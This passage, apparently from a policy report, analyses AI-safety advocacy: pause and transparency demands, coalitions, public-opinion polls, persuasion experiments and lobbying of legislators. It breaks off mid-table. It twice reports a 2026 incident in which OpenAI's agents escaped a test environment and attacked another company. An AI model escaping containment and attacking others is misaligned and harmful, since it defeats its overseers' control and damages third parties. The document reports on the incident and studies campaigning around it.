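Transparency rules require developers to publish their safety plans, admit outside auditors and report serious incidents. Their great advantage is that they can become law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required audits and a means of shutting down very large models. A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped both but required developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Company heads have also become more receptive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published similar proposals for regulation within five weeks of one another.

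Modest rules can also prepare for stronger ones. An agency that reads incident reports has to hire people who understand training runs, and PauseAI's treaty would need such people as inspectors. Evidence from the reports may persuade doubtful legislators. If the danger turns out to be small, the country will have lost little. PauseAI cites the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals as a precedent for banning superhuman AI. That treaty began in 1987 by requiring countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, and governments agreed to a complete phase-out three years later.

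Small steps do not always lead to larger ones. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they continued for decades. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force. Many campaigners conclude from SB 1047 that a campaign might as well ask for what it wants, because AI companies fought the bill hard even though it was moderate. An industry can also take over the agency meant to regulate it. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post says this happened to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was set up to restrain American railways.

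What to demand depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. If they are ten years away, a country can pass a reporting law, learn from it and tighten it, but if they are one year away, the first reports may come too late. A campaigner who is unsure of the timing could ask for reporting rules under which certain findings automatically stop further training. Such rules would be harder to pass than reporting alone, but the campaign would not have to argue later over what the findings mean.

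### Demands that address gradual disempowerment

None of these demands does much about institutions that hand decisions to AI systems that work as intended. Among the large campaigns, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of principles published in March 2026, comes closest to addressing this. It holds that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions, that large changes in work and civic life need democratic support, and that AI must not irreversibly limit people's say over their future. These clauses describe the right worry, but if a company broke one, no one could prove it.

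Campaigners could make their demands checkable. For example, they could ask a tax office to publish which decisions it has delegated to software and how often staff overrule it. If staff never overrule the software, it may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking its recommendations. An auditor could find out which by inserting recommendations known to be wrong. The office could also work without the software for a week each year. Such rules would show whether people can still take back control of that one office. They would cost money, and a company that adopted them alone could lose business to rivals that didn't, so they would probably have to cover whole sectors.

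People who fear gradual disempowerment also disagree about the remedy. The Declaration would deny AI systems legal personhood. Salib and Goldstein would do nearly the opposite and give AI systems the legal right to make contracts and hold property.

### How the demand chooses the allies

Many people who earn their living from AI will sign a letter about pacing its development, but few will march for a global halt. Unions have reasons to care about jobs, and churches about children and family life. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public worries less about extinction from AI than about job losses and harm to relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A campaign that needs many supporters therefore has a reason to include these other concerns in its demands.

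The Declaration is the clearest attempt to do so. Its 33 principles include the ban on superintelligence and the requirement for off-switches, along with rules on addictive chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives. A legislator of either party can find an endorser whom her voters trust. The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

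With 33 principles, almost everyone can find one to support, but few will fight equally hard for all of them. A legislature could pass the rules on children and labels but leave out the ban, and some of the coalition might reasonably be satisfied. PauseAI avoids that risk by making a single demand, but its supporters still have mixed motives. An Australian organiser estimates that about half the people who join in Australia care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the marchers come from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. PauseAI tries to distance itself from general hostility to AI, and after Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, readers from the movement complained about being labelled anti-AI. Yet PauseAI organised its largest march with groups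 concerned about present harms.

Critics call some of these coalitions "astroturf", meaning campaigns that wealthy backers have disguised as popular movements. Their main target is Humans First, which recruits conservatives. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that other Trump allies are suspicious of the group because effective altruists helped found it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and its donors have long funded work on AI risk. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a much more hostile account, calls Humans First a vehicle for censorship.

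The Declaration itself began at the top. Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes a January gathering of about 90 leaders at a New Orleans hotel, each unaware of who else was coming. A draft on a Future of Life Institute website is labeled "Draft Preamble by FLI", and much of its wording survives in the final text. In the institute's own announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) says that the coalition wrote the principles in several workshops and ratified them together. Hardin also mentions an advertising campaign by the institute costing up to $8 million.

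A campaign started by a few organisers can still have real support. The teachers' union has its own members and reasons to sign, and it can withdraw. Humans First would be easier to judge if it named its donors and showed what its supporters do when nobody pays for the event. The same test applies to the other side. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) accuses a group with AI industry backing of paying social media influencers for undisclosed advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project is not neutral, since it endorsed the Declaration.

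### Objections to slowing AI

If one country stops, its rivals may overtake it. In proposals from 2024 and 2025, PauseAI urged individual countries to act "right now", while admitting that none could be expected to wait for long alone. Da Rui and Fournes now say that the demand is "never a unilateral pause". According to a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has similarly argued that a pause needs several countries and effective verification. As evidence that China might join, da Rui and Fournes point to a 2024 Communist Party document that called for oversight of AI safety and a 2025 Chinese safety framework that listed loss of control among the risks. They also mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. Nobody has yet shown that the main rivals would accept an international pause or that each could detect cheating by the others.

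Another worry is that computing power would accumulate during a halt and cause a sudden leap in AI afterwards. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power a given sum buys has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year halt and 256 times greater after twenty. The problem is much smaller for short halts, since the increase after two years would be only about 1.7 times. Governments could lift a long halt in stages. PauseAI would also pause the relevant chip improvements, which is a reasonable reply but extends the demand from a few AI companies to the whole chip industry.

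A halt on training may also miss the main source of progress. Tan observes that developers increasingly improve results by giving a finished model more computing power each time someone uses it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by PauseAI's founder, proposes controlling access to the computing power itself. That could in principle cover both training models and running them, although distinguishing dangerous uses from the ordinary running of a popular product would be difficult.

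Some people would rather pause AI when it reaches human level than now, because they expect little danger before then and want the AI's help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) replies that a later pause would be harder to achieve, because companies would be earning more from AI by then and governments would depend on it more. Better systems could speed up safety research, as the advocates of waiting argue, but neither side can say by how much.

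Belrose's most serious objection, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, is that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. PauseAI answers that it does not propose to centralise AI development in one organisation. It adds that governments control nuclear material without ruling the world, and that a race could leave a few companies with enormous power. These replies work fairly well while training needs huge data centres that inspectors can find. But PauseAI itself expects training to become possible on home computers one day, and suggests considering limits on hardware and on the publication of training methods. Enforcing those limits would require much closer surveillance of ordinary people.

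A demand for a halt also has to say how the halt would end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett fears that calls for regulation will keep growing until a permanent ban becomes thinkable. PauseAI would let development resume once building "provably safe" AI becomes possible, but no one knows whether that standard is achievable or who would certify it. Officials who had gained power from the halt would have a reason to keep it going, and the objection that a halt could become permanent remains unanswered.

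Finally, delaying AI could lead to more deaths by postponing new medicines and economic growth. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects that growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would keep finding uses for existing systems. That would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean roughly 20 million more deaths. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, a one-year halt would have to lower the chance of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, and a ten-year halt by two and a half points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a halt would remove most of it would readily accept either delay. Belrose thinks a global pause would do more harm than good, in which case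 the delay would have no benefit to offset those deaths.

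## Persuading the public

A campaign can try to change what people believe about AI, for example by explaining how a system might escape human control. It can also use framing, which changes which of their existing beliefs people think of when they judge a proposal. Or it can try to make the issue more salient, so that people act on what they already believe.

Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a law that would limit AI. She scores the danger it would reduce at 6 out of 10 and the medical progress it might delay at 4, but she gives the progress 70% of her attention and the danger 30%. Her overall score for the law is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.0, so she opposes it. An alarming report that increased her score for the danger from 6 to 10 would raise the overall score to +0.2. A message that taught her nothing new but led her to give the danger half her attention would raise it to +1.0.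 Neither would affect her vote if she chooses candidates based on food prices.

### What the public already thinks

The share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The increase followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but researchers and company heads also signed open letters in 2023 that called for a pause in AI development and warned of extinction. It is not possible to tell from these figures how much of the increase the letters caused.

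Pew's surveys show little sign that the best-known recent attempt to persuade the public had an effect. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, came out in September 2025. Pew's figure was 50% that June and 52% a year later. The difference may be chance, since the later survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The book could still have changed what people think about extinction, which Pew's question does not mention.

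Worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown more clearly. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%.

Some people who were already concerned may also have become more concerned, which Pew's question would not measure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. By October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government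 to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

### How the question changes the answer

Campaigners for a pause often cite polls in which most people support one. In 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a similar question, but played down the number of technology leaders who had called for the pause and mentioned that others disagreed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) instead had 1,007 likely voters choose between policies in June 2026. One was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

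| Who asked | What they asked | For a halt | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Support or oppose a pause, in three wordings | 58–61% | 19–23% opposed it |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | The same, in a more neutral wording | 51% | 25% opposed it |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% chose no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% chose standards |
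| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control over it | 82% | 8% disagreed |

Mentioning disagreement may not be the reason Rethink Priorities' poll found lower support. Support was still 60% when one of YouGov's wordings included an opposing view. Rethink Priorities counted 20% of respondents as neutral, and its respondents came from a different pool than YouGov's.

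Support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's polls depends on the alternative, which is why the results can seem inconsistent. As a group, voters ranked mandatory standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last. The pattern was the same in its poll on local data centres, where 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

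The 82% who would hold back smarter-than-human AI are harder to reconcile with the 21% who chose the ban. The two proposals differ somewhat, since a system could be more powerful than today's and still fall short of human intelligence. But people also tend to agree with a statement when a pollster reads them only one, because they don't have to give up an alternative. Supporting the ban meant giving up the standards, which included safeguards that would stop AI from evading human control. Many people who support a pause do so because they think nobody knows how to build such safeguards, but the question was worded as if companies could.

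So a campaigner can truthfully say that most people would support a ban if the legislature would otherwise do nothing, but most of those supporters would probably prefer credible standards once somebody proposed them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found the same preference for going slower. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to keep up with China. A 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, had already found that 72% favoured slowing down and 8% favoured speeding up.

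Wording can also change how dangerous AI seems. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, months after Monmouth University had found 9%. Monmouth's poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, although it also offered fewer possible answers.

Breakdowns by age are no more reliable. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73% of those over 64, but Pew found almost no gap between its youngest and oldest groups that month. In October the Associated Press-NORC poll found more concern among the young. There is some reason to trust Pew more than the AI Policy Institute, because Pew recruits its panel at random, whereas the Institute used panels that people choose to join. A campaign that used a single poll to decide which age group to target could easily choose the wrong one.

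Evidence from outside the United States also suggests that the public favours caution. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Overall, they slightly preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. This is a difficulty for supporters of a treaty on frontier AI, which would need both countries. The proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, so opinion on frontier development could differ.

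### Changing what people believe

Single arguments about AI risk seem to change few minds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and then estimated again. The average starting estimate was 24%, though half the people put it at 11% or less. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate afterwards, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap that wide between those who raised their estimate and those who lowered it would still turn up roughly one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points.

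Counterarguments made a larger difference. In an early round, AI Impacts listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The sample was tiny, but people would also hear objections from opponents in a real campaign.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was introduced like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. This is a problem for anyone who tests messages by asking people which they find compelling, because a message can be rated highly without persuading anyone.

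The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. It told people that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, when many people's own estimates were already higher. One commenter suggested that this was why it did badly. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, and arguments about hostile or superior new agents were less effective. This ranking would help campaigners worried about gradual disempowerment, but the main poll had fewer than fifty people per argument, so the order could easily change in another sample.

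A longer encounter may work better. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised objections for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

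That jump exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the paper uses the midpoint of each range, so a few people moving to the next range can shift the median by twenty points. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The fifteen people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. Nine of them raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

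The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an extreme title, and it began with estimates far above those of AI researchers, whose median in a 2023 survey was 5%. The Harvard question included the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. There was no comparison group and no later survey, and the speaker co-wrote both the book and the paper. The result suggests that an hour's discussion can affect interested newcomers, but it doesn't show how the same talk would affect people who came to a town hall for another reason.

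Events may persuade people who are unconvinced by warnings from authorities. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to people who would earlier have dismissed it as fearmongering. Most of them had not previously heard of the incident.

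Engagious does not report how many people took part, and the incident was probably not the only cause of the improvement, because Engagious also changed the script between the rounds. In August it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Still, the July result agrees with AI Impacts' finding about expert opinion, and listeners have an obvious reason to distrust a warning from someone who keeps building the thing he warns about.

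People in the July groups supported all six safety policies in the script, including an off switch and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end human control, though a campaign for a global halt probably would, because a halt would require giving up much more.

### Whether to lead with extinction

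Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigners should lead with harms close to people's lives. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Jobs ranked first, with children close behind. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

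The paper suggests that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about events unlike anything they have experienced. The first explanation rests on a psychological theory with a shaky record, since a large attempt to reproduce one of its classic experiments failed. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, however. The paper's explanation is that viewers then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

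Their test can rank messages but cannot show that any of them works, because one would come first even if none moved people. It also relies on people's judgment of what is compelling, which AI Impacts' argument about music gives some reason to doubt. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could skew the average. An unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written warning about extinction could have done the same for that theme. Nobody in the study had to sign or do anything. Several of the authors work for organisations that campaign on AI.

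Although jobs were the winning theme, people in focus groups rarely saw them as a political matter. They cared a great deal about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children did well more consistently, and Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

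People who would rather emphasize the risk of extinction worry that a campaign about children will lead only to laws about children, such as age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to create demand for broader measures, but they did not test whether a parent who signs a petition about chatbots would later support inspections of AI companies.

A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about homework and jobs is hiding her main reason for acting. If listeners find out, they may distrust the rest of what she says. Opponents already accuse groups such as Humans First of concealing their real purpose. Her silence could also mislead people who never find out, since they may reasonably assume that anyone who expected a catastrophe would mention it.

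Those who would rather focus on nearer harms reply that an honest warning achieves nothing if people stop listening. Some critics go further and think that warnings of extinction do damage by taking attention away from people whom AI is harming now. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

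*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophes throughout.

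One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the third, larger experiment, so it was probably chance. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as refuting the distraction charge. That seems fair for individual readers over a few minutes, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A grant-maker with a fixed budget, for example, has to choose between causes.

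For someone who fears gradual disempowerment, job loss is an early part of the danger, but a campaigner still has to explain why losing a wage could also mean losing a say in government. For someone who fears a sudden takeover, jobs are a separate subject, and talking about them is mainly a way to get people to listen.

Engagious' August script suggests a compromise. It began with jobs, children and data centres, then covered the Hugging Face incident before raising threats to humanity and the laws that might reduce them. Listeners heard the whole case, in an order that gave them reasons to keep listening. But Engagious did not compare this script with one that opened with extinction, and none of these studies followed people for months to see which opening led more of them to act.

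### From agreeing to acting

People never act on most of what they say in surveys. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About 43% said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but about 3% signed when they reached the end of the survey and could click through to it.

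The researchers had also shown some of them a statement by an invented politician that was hopeful, gloomy or balanced about AI's effect on jobs and the economy. The gloomy statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The hopeful and balanced ones lowered willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. This is discouraging for campaigners, since none of the statements significantly increased willingness to sign. The paper's claim that "politicizing" AI reduces mobilisation is supported only for the hopeful and balanced statements. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

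The experiment also helps explain why AI had not yet divided the parties. Political messages on other subjects often push people further towards the side they already favour. In the experiment, the gloomy statement mostly affected optimists and the hopeful one pessimists, so opinions moved closer together. A party that took an extreme position would gain few devoted supporters, and it could not be sure which voters would lose their jobs. The parties could now be starting to divide. In October 2026 about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and data centres had become prominent in major races. The parties still largely agreed on the need for human control.

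AI also competes with other issues for the public's concern. When Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* (2026) asked Americans in February to name the country's most important problem, 29% named the government or its leaders and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. Respondents weren't given a list to choose from, so this is a much harder test than asking whether AI is a serious risk. Three-quarters of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, but they may have been predicting other people's priorities as much as stating their own.

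The public had reached the opinion stage of the outcome ladder by 2023, when most Americans already wanted AI to slow down. Three years of majorities have not by themselves produced a binding limit on frontier development, and most voters have not reached the next stage, priority. They may not all need to. In a hypothetical district of 500,000 adults that matched the national figure, 320,000 would think AI is developing too fast. If one in a thousand of them wrote to their representative, she would receive 320 letters. In the Australian volunteer's story, a politician's office had received none on the subject. Finding those few hundred people is a different task from winning over the median voter, and a message that does poorly in a national test might still move them.

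A representative who gets the letters still has to decide what the writers want. If most of them write only that AI is moving too fast, she can respond with safety standards, a children's bill or a committee hearing. An industry lobbyist can also show her a poll in which voters prefer standards to a ban by three to one.

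## Persuading experts and officials

A legislator may think AI is dangerous and still say nothing, because she expects her colleagues to find the idea absurd. Campaigners can sometimes change that by persuading a few well-placed people, even if public opinion stays the same. Once a famous scientist warns that AI could escape human control, other scientists risk less by agreeing, and a minister who wants to spend money on the problem can cite the warning. Campaigners can also draft a bill for a legislator, so that she only has to be willing to introduce it.

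Suppose a hundred legislators are all privately worried about AI. Ten would say so unprompted, twenty more would speak once ten others had, thirty once thirty had, and the last forty once sixty had, so all hundred would speak. If the group of twenty waited for eleven colleagues instead of ten, only the first ten would speak, although a private survey would find a hundred worried legislators in both cases. If a campaigner then persuaded one of the twenty to speak without waiting, the other 89 would follow. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* uses this reasoning to explain how protests grow. The reasoning may fit parliaments better, since their members watch one another closely.

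### The two letters of 2023

Oxford researchers warned a House of Commons committee about AI in January 2023, before either of that year's famous letters. They said that superhuman AI could kill everyone and that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*.

Two months later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The total later passed 31,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay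 on the market, which made the demand narrower than many people assumed.

No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. When the six months ran out, the institute claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and GPT-4 a week before it, and either could have led to hearings without the letter. The EU had been working on its law since 2021.

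The letter therefore reached the attention stage of the outcome ladder, and there is little evidence that it got further by itself. Transformer notes that the letter gave PauseAI its central idea, so some of its effect may have come later through other people's campaigns.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action, which is probably why the company heads could sign.

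Officials soon quoted the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address that September, as did Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in a speech on AI in October. Legislators were still using its wording two years later. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a Labour politician, repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. This repetition is strong evidence that the statement gave officials a respectable way to talk about extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would have done nothing without it.

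### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute, the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and quotes the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good on why it can be worth taking science fiction seriously.

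Sunak's speech suggests that the extinction statement influenced him, but his government was interested in AI before the statement came out. In April, a month earlier, it announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, which later became the institute. Ministers at first wanted the taskforce to build up British AI as well as make AI safe. Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement. The statement may have helped turn the government's interest towards extinction and towards a summit, which Sunak announced in June, but the company heads could have done that in private.

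The declaration was a promise that nobody could enforce. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. A letter from DSIT, the UK's technology department, confirms that the governments present agreed to support the report. Other countries set up institutes modelled on Britain's. These have staff and budgets, but the British one has no legal right to test a company's model. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

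The institute's clearest political effect came three years after its launch. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. He said controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, which should end with a "Manchester compact" in November 2027.

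A prime minister who cites his own experts is much harder to ridicule than one who cites campaigners, so this looks like officials gaining permission to act. But Burnham had other reasons to speak, because he was also telling MPs about an AI-assisted cyberattack on the department that pays welfare benefits, and several AI companies had admitted to security incidents over the summer.

Successes of this kind can be lost when the officials who delivered them leave. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with helping to secure President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required some transparency from developers. President Trump rescinded the order. The American counterpart of the British institute still exists under another name, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

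### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Wozniak, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and more than 100,000 people later added their names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the sentence about extinction, but they did not sign this statement, which would have restricted their own companies' work.

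Some signatories took the demand into politics. The *LabourList* article, published that December, called for a British law banning the pursuit of superintelligence, with the AI Security Institute (the safety institute's new name) as regulator. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill. In February 2026 the Labour peer Hunt urged Britain to lead the way to an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

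The House of Lords had debated superintelligence a few weeks earlier. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister said the government was prepared to take further action but declined to speculate about legislation.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill would outlaw what their employers were trying to build, and few people in their position would have publicly supported such a law in 2023.

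It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. The American bill came eleven months after it but only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some officials were also reaching similar conclusions on their own. Six days before the statement, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his agency needed to consider future risks from AI systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library later quoted him in a briefing for peers. The statement's most visible result is promises from individual legislators, none of whom can bring about a ban without a government's support.

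### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, which briefs legislators, grew out of the AI company Conjecture. In Britain, two of its staff usually meet a member of parliament or a peer, explain the danger and ask them to sign a short statement. The statement says that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it promised.

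In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says MPs and their staff told ControlAI early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first few signatures were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily, and once about 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. This is roughly what would happen if legislators were waiting for one another to sign, though ControlAI's staff had also had more practice by then.

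By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these supporters, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI says about 48.5% of the politicians it briefed who were not already supporters later signed. At that rate, 160 first meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, which means many supporters must have signed by email or before their meeting. Politicians who accepted a meeting were also probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation.

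The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rates it among the fastest. Its evidence deserves some caution because it comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, a connection they disclose.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | Signatures per month | Result |
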